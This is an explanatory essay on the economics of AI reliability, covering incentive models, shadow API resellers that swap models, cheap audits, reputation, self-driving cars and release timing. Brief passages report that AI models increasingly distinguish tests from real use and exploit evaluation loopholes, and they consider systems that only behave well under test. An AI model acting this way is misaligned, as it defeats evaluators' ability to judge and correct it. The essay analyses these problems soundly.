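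Suppose *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 3 and *C*₂₂ = 1. If the tasks do not affect each other, *C*₁₂ is zero and the worker should receive the full value of the measured work, so α = 1. If work on one task makes the other slightly harder, with *C*₁₂ = 0.2, the best reward drops to 0.4. At *C*₁₂ = 0.5 it is −0.5, so the employer would do best to penalise success at the measured task. If work on one task makes the other easier, with *C*₁₂ = −0.2, the best reward rises to 1.6.

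In an AI market, the buyers correspond to the employer and the provider to the worker. Buyers reward speed, fluency and benchmark scores, which they can see, but most cannot measure reliability. Engineers and computing time used to raise benchmark scores are not available for finding rare failures, which makes *C*₁₂ positive. Other work improves both scores and reliability. For example, an agent that handles tool failures better will score higher and fail less often. The Princeton University finding that accuracy rose quickly while reliability rose slowly is consistent with the two competing for effort, but also with reliability being the harder engineering problem, so it does not settle the sign of *C*₁₂.

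An employer who sees teachers drilling for the test can stop paying for test scores, but nobody sets α for a whole market. Even if a hospital ignores the leaderboards, its provider will still chase high scores as long as other customers choose by them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A provider could likewise make a separate team responsible for reliability and not tie that team's pay to benchmark scores or launch dates, but it will do so only if it expects to gain from being reliable.

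Strong rewards can also spoil the measurement. The paper mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. An AI provider could cheat on benchmarks in the same way by training its model on the test questions.

### Cost cuts that a contract cannot rule out

A seller may also find a way to cut costs that lowers quality as a side effect. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses this problem for governments that pay private companies to run services, with prisons as the main example. A contract can set the basic terms, but it cannot rule out every harmful way to save money, such as hiring fewer or less qualified guards.

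In their model, the contractor puts effort *e* into finding savings, which cuts its costs by *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*) to the government. The contractor keeps the savings and does not pay for the lost quality, so it continues until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of money, or *c*′(*e*) = 1. Society would be better off if the contractor stopped earlier, when *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1.

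Suppose that *c*(*e*) = 4√*e* and *b*(*e*) = *e*/2. The contractor chooses *e* = 4, which saves 8 and destroys quality worth 2. After subtracting the effort of 4, society gains 8 − 2 − 4 = 2. The best choice for society would be *e* = 1.78, with savings of 5.33, a quality loss of 0.89 and a net gain of 2.67. But the contractor would then earn only 3.56 instead of 4.

Some of the cost cutting in this example is worthwhile. Hart and colleagues assumed that the damage from a cut never exceeds the savings. That assumption may not hold for AI, where skipping a check could save a fraction of a cent but lead to a wrong refund of several hundred dollars.

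The contractor in the model can also work on improving quality, but it does too little because it has to negotiate with the government over payment and gets only half of the benefit. A government employee, who is easier to replace, often has even less reason to try. The paper therefore predicts that private contractors will always be cheaper but that their quality may be higher or lower. It does not support a general claim that for-profit companies deliver worse quality.

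These two theories describe different decisions at an AI company. Effort moves to measured tasks when engineers work on raising a benchmark score instead of fixing rare failures. A harmful cost cut happens when the company runs the same system more cheaply, for example by letting the model reason for less time before it answers, or by quantization, which stores the numbers inside the model less precisely.

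In the prison model, the government can see that the prison has got worse, but it cannot prove this to a court and has no other prison to use, so the problem is also not quite hidden quality. A contract for an AI agent can set the price, response time and hours of availability, but it is much harder to write a clause about how the agent should handle a case nobody has thought of. A deployer could see an agent get worse after an update and have no breach of contract to complain about.

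Hart and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if customers can judge quality and choose among many competing suppliers. Any cut that hurts customers then lowers the price they will pay, so the supplier cuts only as far as it should. A software firm that has good automatic tests and can switch models in an afternoon comes close to meeting these conditions. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one provider is closer to the government with one prison.

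### A model of two AI providers

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, modelled how competition between two AI providers affects their investment in reliability. Each provider chooses to offer either a low-quality model or a reliable one, and then the two compete on price. The reliable model saves the average user *v* in losses from errors, but its slower responses reduce each user's benefit by ℓ. It also costs the provider *c* more per user to run, plus a fixed amount *F* to develop.

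All users notice that the reliable model is slower, but only a share λ can understand proof of reliability, such as an auditor's report. The others benefit from reliability if they buy it but ignore it when choosing. The reliable model's average perceived advantage is therefore λ*v* − ℓ.

Users also have their own reasons to prefer one provider, such as software that already works with it. The strength of these preferences is *t*. If both providers offer the low-quality model, they split the market and each earns *t*/2. If only one offers the reliable model, price competition leads to the following result:

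- its profit on each user is (3*t* + λ*v* − ℓ − *c*)/3;
- its share of the users is (3*t* + λ*v* − ℓ − *c*)/6*t*;
- its total profit is the product of the two minus the development cost, or (3*t* + λ*v* − ℓ − *c*)²/18*t* − *F*.

Even if development is free, this is more than *t*/2 only when the perceived benefit, λ*v*, is greater than the loss from delay, ℓ, plus the extra running cost, *c*.

For example, if *t* = 1, *c* = 0.3, ℓ = 0.1 and *v* = 1.5, each user of the reliable model avoids errors worth 1.5 at a cost of 0.4 in delay and computing, a net gain of 1.1. This example leaves out certification, which a reliable provider can pay for in the full model to raise λ.

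| Share of users who understand the proof (λ) | Reliable provider's market share | Its profit before *F* (staying low earns 0.50) | Offering reliability pays if *F* is below | One reliable provider raises welfare if *F* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 0.47 | Never | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 58% | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 68% | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

In this example, becoming reliable can raise a provider's profit only if λ, the share of users who can recognise reliability, is above about 27%. At λ = 0.2, a provider that becomes reliable earns less than it would by staying at low reliability, even if development costs nothing. At λ = 0.6, it earns more if the development cost *F* is below about 0.18.

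The last column measures the gain to users and providers together. It counts the net benefit of 1.1 for every user of the reliable model, whether or not that user understood the proof, and subtracts a small amount for users who end up with a provider they would otherwise like less. At λ = 0.6, a reliable provider would make society better off for any *F* up to 0.63, but neither firm will become one if *F* is above 0.18. Zhang, Li and Bao call the range in between a quality trap. No good seller is driven out of the market in this range, because neither firm builds the reliable model, though either could. At λ = 0.2, the trap runs from 0 to 0.53.

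The paper attributes the trap to users who cannot interpret the proof, but the bottom row of the table shows that this is only part of the cause. Even if every user understands the proof, the trap remains between 0.43 and 0.72. The reliable provider then charges 0.67 more than the price when both firms stay low, for a product worth 1.4 more to each user after the delay. Users keep the difference, so the provider's profit understates the benefit it provides. In this example, raising λ from 0.2 to 1 shrinks the trap by roughly half.

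The results also depend on each firm selling a single model to everyone, but AI companies commonly sell several. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a firm can sell the reliable model at a separate price to only the fifth of users who understand the proof, and the low-quality model to everyone else. By the same formulas, reliability pays for any *F* below about 0.09, whereas with a single model it never paid. A reliable version for hospitals or banks could therefore be profitable even in a market where most customers ignore reliability.

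Cautious users who cannot read an audit report might still guess from prices which model is more reliable, since at λ = 0.6 the reliable model costs 1.47 and its rival 0.83. The paper rules this out by assuming that these users give no weight to reliability. It also models only two firms, so it cannot show what happens when a newcomer enters and specialises in reliable systems.

The model's most serious limitation is that each user buys only once, so no firm can earn or lose a reputation. Zhang, Li and Bao defend this assumption by arguing that repeated use teaches people little if they cannot recognise errors. That is reasonable for legal advice to lay people, but not for code that a customer can test in seconds. The values of λ, *v* and *F* in the example are also invented rather than estimated for any real AI market. The model shows how a market could settle on low quality, but not how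 often this happens.

### Resellers that swap the model

The most direct evidence of hidden quality cuts in AI comes from companies that sell access to models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The customer chooses a model by name and pays that model's price, but sees only the text that comes back. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a seller can save on computing by answering with a smaller model or a quantized (lower-precision) version of the chosen one.

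*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. These services claim to pass requests on to well-known models, often for customers in countries where the official providers do not sell. The study found 17 such services, used in 187 research papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of them.

The researchers tested three popular resellers in depth, with eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one seller). They sent each endpoint a set of chosen questions and compared the style of its answers with that of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, matched a different model from the one advertised. The technique was right 96% of the time on six endpoints whose true models the team knew, so chance errors are unlikely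 to explain so many mismatches.

Judging by their fingerprints, six of the eleven appeared to serve a plainly weaker model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini, for example, looked like the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. A seventh appeared to serve an older release of the advertised model. The other four appeared to serve larger or newer models than the customer had asked for, which may be the result of careless routing but is hardly a way to save on quality.

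Two of the six downgrades are also doubtful. Two resellers' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B by its fingerprint, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers sent different requests to different models.

In the GPT-4o-mini case, a buyer who tested only science questions would probably have missed the swap. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. On the mathematics test, it scored 3.3%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

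The largest drop in the study was on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. On a legal test it lost more than 40 points. The fingerprint identified the right model at all three resellers, so the drop is not evidence that they substituted another model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have cut the time the model could spend reasoning. If so, this is a clear case of quality shading, since buyers got the model they were promised but with less reasoning behind its answers. But the scores were almost identical at three supposedly independent sellers, so a shared technical fault, such as software that cut answers short, could also explain the drop.

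Across the 24 endpoints, a higher price relative to the official one did not predict a smaller loss of accuracy, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers compare this market to Akerlof's, but resellers that send requests to a cheaper model are choosing their own quality, so this is more a case of shading than of adverse selection.

This evidence is all from unofficial resellers. It does not show that OpenAI, Google or any other developer swaps models on its own customers. The resellers had little to lose compared with an established company, since most were anonymous and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

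### Cheap audits

For a time, detecting a swap looked very difficult. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized version, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical test that compared larger samples of text did better, but it stopped working when the seller used the quantized version for only 20% of requests. A seller could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and use the real model for those. Cai and colleagues concluded that no method based on software alone could reliably catch a seller determined to cheat.

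Quantization may do little harm. In one comparison, a quantized version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge benchmark, against 78.2% for the original. Quality cuts that are hard to detect will often be small, although an average score could hide an increase in rare failures.

A method from October 2026 is much better at catching swaps between different models. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the fact that honest sellers also run the same model in slightly different ways. A seller may use a different temperature, for example, a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random. Such differences shift all the answers a little, whereas a swapped model produces individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The audit uses this difference as follows:

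1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and collects the answers.
2. A local copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each answer is, compared with what it would typically write itself.
3. The auditor adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the answers are, on average, no more surprising than they should be. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
4. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. If there are more than honest variation would explain, the seller fails.

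Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. It raised a false alarm in 6.9% of audits at the worst endpoint and in well under 1% at most of the others. To measure detection, they replaced a known share of answers with answers from other models. When they replaced one in ten, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median detection rate was 99%.

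| Model that secretly answers 10% of requests | Caught, short answers | Caught, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Advertised as Qwen3.8-27B:* | | |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own service | 42% | 0% |
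| *Advertised as Gemma-4-31B:* | | |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative with a different design | 89% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The method is weakest when the seller substitutes the previous release of the same model. That release has the same number of parameters, so it should cost about as much to run, and a seller would have little reason to make this swap.

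Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. A weekly audit would therefore cost under $9 a year in API charges and take about seven hours of processor time, plus setup work. If each audit has a 69% chance of catching the seller and uses fresh requests, at least one of three audits would catch the seller 97% of the time. Because the test sometimes raises false alarms, an auditor should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone. The requests are ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, so a seller would struggle to recognise them as a test.

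*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes another method, which does not need a copy of the model. The tester prompts an endpoint for random numbers or strings and compares the answers with those from a trusted source. This works because models differ in the "random" answers they tend to produce. When sellers swapped the model on 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. These figures cover only pairs of models that the method can tell apart. A seller could also learn to recognise requests for random numbers and use the advertised model to answer them.

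Cheap audits may remove most of the problem for models that anyone can download. A seller that answers a tenth of its requests with a model that costs half as much saves 5% of its computing bill, and any suspicious customer can now expose the swap for a few cents. Some websites already test resellers for swapped models.

Closed models are harder to audit because customers lack the copy of the model that the October 2026 method requires. The developers have a copy and could use it to check resellers. Cai and colleagues instead favour a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which model it is running. In their test, it reduced words produced per second by less than 3% under heavy use, but it protects customers only if the seller agrees to install it.

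An audit of this kind shows which model is answering but little about how well the seller runs it. The Gemini endpoints that did badly on medical questions all passed the fingerprint test. Honest sellers also differ. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that offered the same model and found measurable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they traced to quantization and low-level software. If a developer shortens the reasoning time of its own model and keeps the name, there may be no official version left to compare it with. Customers can detect such a change only if they kept results from tests they ran before the update.

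## When reputation and repeat custom keep quality up

A provider that secretly cuts quality keeps the savings only as long as customers keep paying. If a hospital notices that its note-writing system has got worse, it can cancel its subscription, warn other hospitals and ignore the provider's next product. The large AI providers have a lot to lose because their names are well known, their customers get a chance to leave every few months, and they recover the cost of developing a model only through later sales. One exposed cut in quality could cost them far more than it saved.

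### How much honesty has to pay

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) works out when this threat is strong enough. In their model, no court enforces promises about quality, and managers do not value honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot check quality before they pay, but they talk to each other. If a seller cheats one buyer, all of them know by the next period and never again believe its promises of high quality.

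Even under these favourable conditions, sellers stay honest only if the price is above the cost of making a good product. If competition has pushed the price down to that cost, an honest seller earns nothing above its costs and so loses nothing when its customers leave, whereas cheating gives it one profitable period. The premium over cost has to be large enough that the seller would rather keep earning it than cheat once and lose it.

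Suppose a good product costs *c*H to make and a bad one *c*L, and the seller charges a premium *m* above *c*H. The interest rate per period is *r*, and *q* is the chance per period that buyers discover cheating.

1. Cheating for one period saves *c*H − *c*L.
2. If buyers find out, the seller loses the premium in every later period. An endless stream of *m* per period, starting next period, is worth *m*/*r* today.
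3. Buyers find out with probability *q*, so the expected loss is *qm*/*r*.
4. Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which means *m* ≥ (*r*/*q*)(*c*H − *c*L).

The same condition applies to a seller that plans to cheat until it is caught. If sellers cannot expand their output when they cheat, Klein and Leffler's assumptions correspond to *q* = 1. The idea that buyers might miss the cheating comes from Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, which became a journal article in 1983. Shapiro gave a product's safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after purchase.

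With *c*H = 10, *c*L = 6 and *r* = 0.05, the condition gives these results:

| Chance of discovery per period (*q*) | Average wait until discovery | Premium needed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 period | 0.20 | 10.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 0.40 | 10.40 |
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| 0.05 | 20 periods | 4.00 | 14.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 20.00 | 30.00 |

A premium of 2% is enough to keep the seller honest if buyers always notice a bad product within one period, but it has to be 40% if they notice only one time in twenty. Buyers may not be willing to pay that much. Suppose the good product is worth 8 more to them than the bad one, which they can buy openly for 6. They will then pay at most 14, so if *q*, the chance that they notice in a given period, is below 0.05, no price both keeps the seller honest and attracts buyers. When detection is this slow, reputation fails and the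 good product disappears from the market, although it costs only 4 more to make.

### Who can afford to cheat

The example is less discouraging for AI than it looks. An interest rate of 5% suggests that a period is a year, so *q* = 0.05 means cheating stays hidden for twenty years on average. Few faults would stay hidden that long in a product that people use every day. A secure company that expects buyers to notice within two years or so needs a premium of only about 4%.

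But *r* measures how heavily the seller discounts future income, and a company that may not survive discounts it more. A start-up with a 30% chance of closing each year should discount the future at about 50% a year instead of 5%, because 1.05/0.7 = 1.5. Even if buyers have a 50% chance of catching it cheating each year, it needs a premium of 4, the same as the secure company whose cheating stays hidden for twenty years. This is consistent with the behavior of the anonymous resellers that swapped AI models, since several of those resellers soon closed.

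Klein and Leffler pointed out that growing sales, by contrast, reduce the premium a seller needs, because the seller has more future income to protect. If sales grow by 4% a year, the premium in the *q* = 0.05 row drops from 4 to about 0.8. AI sales have grown much faster than that, which should make established providers careful. But many of the new customers in a growing market have not heard about past failures, and Klein and Leffler noted that a steady supply of such customers makes cheating more profitable.

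A premium should also attract competitors, but in these models they cannot undercut it, because buyers who understand the seller's costs will distrust a price below 10.20. Shapiro assumed that a newcomer must first sell its good product at the price of a bad one. The newcomer loses 4 in the first period and then earns 0.20 per period, which is worth exactly 4 at 5% interest, so it only breaks even. An unknown company with a more reliable AI agent would face the same wait as an honest newcomer in Uganda's fertiliser market.

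Established sellers can also make their promises more credible by spending money they cannot recover if customers leave. In Klein and Leffler's account, this includes spending on a famous logo, an expensive shopfront or specialised production equipment. A trained AI model is similar, because it is worth little to a provider that nobody trusts. The margin above running costs that pays for training also gives the provider a reason not to cheat.

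### Watermelons with laser-cut labels

Reputation can fail even when buyers notice every fault. In *Melons as Lemons*, Bai (2024) studied market stalls in Shijiazhuang, China, where the typical household bought a watermelon a week in summer, usually at its local market. Customers learned how sweet a melon was as soon as they cut it open, and households said they would pay 28% more on average for premium melons. In a test, sellers were fairly good at picking out the sweeter melons, while customers could not do it at all. Yet every seller offered a single pile of mixed quality at one price.

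In the summer of 2014, Bai recruited 60 sellers, each in a different market, who agreed to sell a premium pile and a normal pile of watermelons for at least two weeks. In 40 of the markets, surveyors came every morning and labelled the premium melons for free. They put "premium watermelon" stickers on some sellers' melons and laser-cut the same words into other sellers' melons. The laser labels cost more and were harder to fake. Sellers chose the premium melons themselves and nobody vouched for their choice, so the experiment tested reputation and not certification.

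Half of the sellers in each group could also earn a bonus of 100 yuan, about a day's profit, if their premium melons passed two surprise sweetness checks in a week. Bai ended the bonus without warning after six weeks to see whether the sellers would maintain quality on their own.

Sellers without labels went back to a single pile as soon as they were free to. Sellers with stickers kept two piles, but their premium melons were not significantly sweeter than the market average. Some put stickers on everything except the melons that were visibly bad. The laser group's premium melons were sweeter, and those sellers reported spending longer at the wholesale market choosing them. Their profits were 30% to 40% higher than those of sellers without labels, before counting the extra effort, while the sticker group gained nothing. After the bonus ended, quality held up in the laser group and seemed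 to slip in the sticker group.

Bai attributes the difference to what buyers believed at the start. They expected little of a sticker, so a seller who put stickers on good melons would have needed a long time to win their trust. They took the laser label more seriously, tried the melons and learned sooner that they were good. Differences within stalls also accounted for 70% of the total variation in sweetness, so one good melon was weak evidence about the next. Buyers knew each melon's quality immediately but learned slowly how carefully the seller chose melons.

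The same thing can happen with an AI agent that fails at random. A deployer might notice every wrong refund and still need months to tell whether the provider has made the agent less reliable.

When the laser service was no longer available the following season, all the markets went back to undifferentiated piles. Bai suggests that a single stall sells too little to justify buying the machine, but that a larger supplier could profit from it. The big AI providers are more like that larger supplier than the stalls. The experiment doesn't show how long the stalls' own reputations would have lasted, partly because customers may have thought the labelled melons came from a special supplier.

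### The case for relying on AI buyers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured the reliability of AI agents, make a similar case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI systems, because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be worth using. An organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has handled less important ones well. If they are right, a provider cannot sell agents for demanding work until it has made them reliable.

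Narayanan and Kapoor expect market incentives to be adequate for AI in many cases and want regulation to cover the rest. They list industries where competition eroded safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. In their account, companies in those industries could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and consumers could not easily judge safety. Competition stopped eroding safety once regulation made the companies bear that cost.

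A more ambitious version of the argument concerns alignment, or whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Companies that ignore their customers' wishes usually lose to competitors that don't, and few customers want an agent that deceives them or breaks the law on their behalf. As systems become more powerful, governments, journalists and the companies' own employees will add to the pressure. No society would knowingly let a company release a system with a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that wants to sell very powerful AI would therefore have to solve the alignment problem first.

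That conclusion depends on people being able to tell whether a company has solved alignment. Customers who cannot tell an aligned system from one that only behaves well under test will pay the same for both, so market pressure does not lead companies to fix faults that nobody can see yet. The pressure might even do some harm if a provider fixes everything that customers complain about and concludes that its system is safe.

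### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety is good for business comes from self-driving cars. They compare four companies and find that the more careful ones did better, with Waymo ahead and Uber and Cruise either out of the business or leaving it. The fourth, Tesla, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and they left its case open. They believe that safety was a cause of the more careful companies' success and that regulation played a "small but helpful" role. The histories of Waymo, Uber and Cruise support the claim about safety better than the claim about regulation.

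In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona. Uber did not give up straight away, and more than two years after the crash it was promising to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). It eventually had to sell the self-driving unit. The car was a test vehicle and the victim was a pedestrian, so losing dissatisfied riders probably had little to do with the sale. Damage to Uber's wider reputation may have mattered more, but the cost of the programme may have too.

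Regulators played a much clearer part in Cruise's decline. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) recounts that a California commission voted in August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo run commercial taxis without safety drivers in parts of San Francisco, over the objections of city officials. On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a crash. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that it was suspending Cruise's driverless permits immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED (2023), a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the department cited safety and Cruise's failure to disclose the full details of the collision. Within days, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

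Riders might have abandoned Cruise if the department had done nothing, but the suspension came only 22 days after the crash, too soon to tell. Riders would also have struggled to find out that the company was withholding details. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, which is hard to reconcile with a small role for regulation. The rules were light, since Brookings found that no level of government required companies to make a case in advance that their cars were reasonably safe, but the power to withdraw permission was still decisive for Cruise.

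Waymo is the best evidence that the market helps keep quality up. One study of San Francisco suggested that Waymo's crash rate was considerably lower than Cruise's and slightly lower than that of Uber taxis with human drivers, though Brookings treats the result as tentative because the cars had driven so few miles. Waymo also faced regulatory scrutiny. The national road safety agency opened an investigation into 22 incidents in May 2024, and a month later the company updated its software to detect poles better. But regulators could not have made people ride with Waymo, and millions chose to. By 2025, it was providing about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*.

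Those riders came despite widespread distrust of the industry. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans who were afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% to 68% in 2023, and trust fell from 15% in 2021 to 9%. Such distrust hurts careful companies along with careless ones. But Waymo's growth suggests that people who can book a ride, or at least enough of them, do distinguish between companies.

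A safer company beat unsafe ones, but the comparison supports only a limited conclusion because it covers just a handful of companies, and the worst accidents at both Uber and Cruise hurt pedestrians rather than customers. Without the threat of suspension, Cruise might have stayed in the market for years.

### Are AI providers starting to compete on reliability?

Stanford HAI reports that competition among general AI models is moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness, because the best models have become hard to tell apart. Its evidence comes mainly from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored within 22 points of each other. A year earlier, the top four were about 97 points apart. If the scores work like chess ratings, the leader's expected share of votes against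 the fourth-placed model fell from about 64% to 53%.

This shows that capability has become a weaker selling point, but not that reliability has replaced it. Elsewhere the report says only that reliability and other factors "may play a greater role". Buyers can compare prices in minutes, whereas the Princeton University researchers needed thousands of test runs to compare reliability. Providers with similar models might therefore compete mostly on price. In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers have a reason to stay honest only while the price is above cost, so competition that pushes prices down to cost could remove their reason to keep systems reliable.

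If providers were competing on reliability, the more reliable ones would probably also publish evidence of it. Stanford HAI's chapter on responsible AI found that developers instead became less transparent about their models overall in 2025, after improving the year before, and that they rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. Reported AI incidents increased over the same period. The increase may partly reflect wider use, but it gives buyers more evidence for judging providers, provided that they hear about the incidents and connect them to a provider.

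The most direct test would be whether customers leave a provider after a public failure. Total revenue is a poor guide, because in a fast-growing market a provider can lose many angry customers and still report record sales. Renewal rates would be better, especially if compared with competitors' rates before and after the failure. Even then, customers who stay may not mind the failure, or they may mind it a great deal but have built so much around the provider that leaving would hurt them more than staying.

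### Rare failures, unclear blame and harm to outsiders

The chance *q* in the formula is smaller than the chance that something goes wrong, because someone must also notice the failure, connect it to the right seller and recognise it as a sign of low quality rather than bad luck. Recognising low quality takes longer when failures are rare. A deployer that checks 500 cases a year would need 47 years to collect the roughly 23,500 cases needed to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000. If 47 such deployers pooled their results, they could do it in one year, but competing firms often have reasons not to disclose their failures.

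Road deaths are a similar problem. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022 and 42,795 people died, or one for every 75 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 225 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. At 450,000 trips a week and an assumed five miles per trip, that would take almost two years, and a fleet a hundredth the size would take almost two centuries. A large provider can therefore build a record on rare failures that a small competitor cannot match, even if the competitor's product is safer.

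Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it matters how easily people can assign blame. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. After decades of social media, researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces arguably failed to make social media companies take safety seriously, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media. A coding agent that deletes a database is like a car crash, while an AI adviser that nudges thousands of people towards slightly worse financial decisions is closer to social media. When a model, another company's software and a tired nurse all contribute to a hospital's error, the model's developer, the software company and the nurse can each plausibly blame the others.

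Reputation also does little to protect outsiders, because a passenger who arrives on time has little reason to change companies even if the car held up an ambulance on the way. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former senior adviser at the US road safety agency, describes how self-driving cars stop when they cannot resolve an uncertain situation. A stopped car can block a road for hours and keep out emergency vehicles. Cruise cars also drove through active firefighting scenes. Cummings expects companies to cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulation and industry standards prevent it.

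## When it pays to release early and repair later

Releasing early can be profitable even when nobody is deceived. Suppose every buyer of an AI agent knows how often it fails and pays less the more it fails. The provider may still stop testing too early, because it loses sales with each week of delay, while part of the harm from the remaining faults falls on people who are not its customers.

### How long a firm should test

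Suppose the faults in a new agent would cause $20 million of harm if the firm released it today, and every four weeks of testing halves that figure. Each week of delay costs the firm $1 million in profit. Society as a whole also loses $1 million a week, because people wait longer for a useful product.

After *t* weeks of testing, the remaining harm is 20 × 2^(−*t*/4) million dollars. A firm that bears a share *s* of the harm should keep testing as long as one more week saves it more than $1 million. The first week prevents $3.2 million of harm, so a firm that bears all the harm gains from testing, but a firm that bears 20% saves only $0.64 million and releases at once. Each later week prevents less harm. The seventh prevents $1.1 million and the eighth $0.95 million, so the firm that bears all the harm stops after about seven weeks. The exact optimum is *t* = 4 × log₂(3.47*s*) whenever that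 is above zero.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Weeks of testing | Harm left at release | Total cost to society, including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 30% | 0.2 | $19.2 million | $19.5 million |
| 50% | 3.2 | $11.5 million | $14.7 million |
| 75% | 5.5 | $7.7 million | $13.2 million |
| 100% | 7.2 | $5.8 million | $12.9 million |

A firm that bears less than about 29% of the harm does not test at all, so a rule that raised its share from 5% to 25% would not change the release date. A firm's share could easily be below 29% even when its buyers are well informed. If buyers suffer a fifth of the harm and outsiders suffer the rest, buyers will discount the price only for their own fifth.

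Competition makes delay more expensive for a firm. Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar agent, and each week of waiting now costs the firm $3 million, mostly because customers go to the rival. Society loses less, because those customers still get an agent. If society's loss stays at $1 million a week, seven weeks of testing is still best for society, but even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes will stop after six days. Making firms pay for harm therefore won't make them test long enough if they are also racing for customers.

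The result also depends on how well testing works. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. If testing in the example took eight weeks instead of four to halve the harm, a firm would not test at all unless it bore at least 58% of the harm.

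Bengio and colleagues also report others' argument that developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk assessment, but they do not estimate how large the problem is.

### Why software companies sell first and fix later

A software patch costs about as much to write for ten thousand customers as for ten million. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) bases its model of release dates on this fact. If a fix costs $2 million to develop and almost nothing to copy, it costs $200 per customer with ten thousand customers and 20 cents with ten million. A carmaker has to pay for parts and labour for every car it recalls, so selling more cars does little to reduce the cost per car. A software company with a larger market therefore has more reason to release early, with more bugs, and repair them later.

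In the model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This may be because a monopolist sells to fewer customers than it could, which weakens the advantage of a large market.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang's 2003 working paper also considers two competing firms. The firm whose product offers customers more value enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs, but it also spends more on patches. Its customers are still better served because they get the product sooner and better support afterwards, so a buggy early release doesn't prove that the market has failed.

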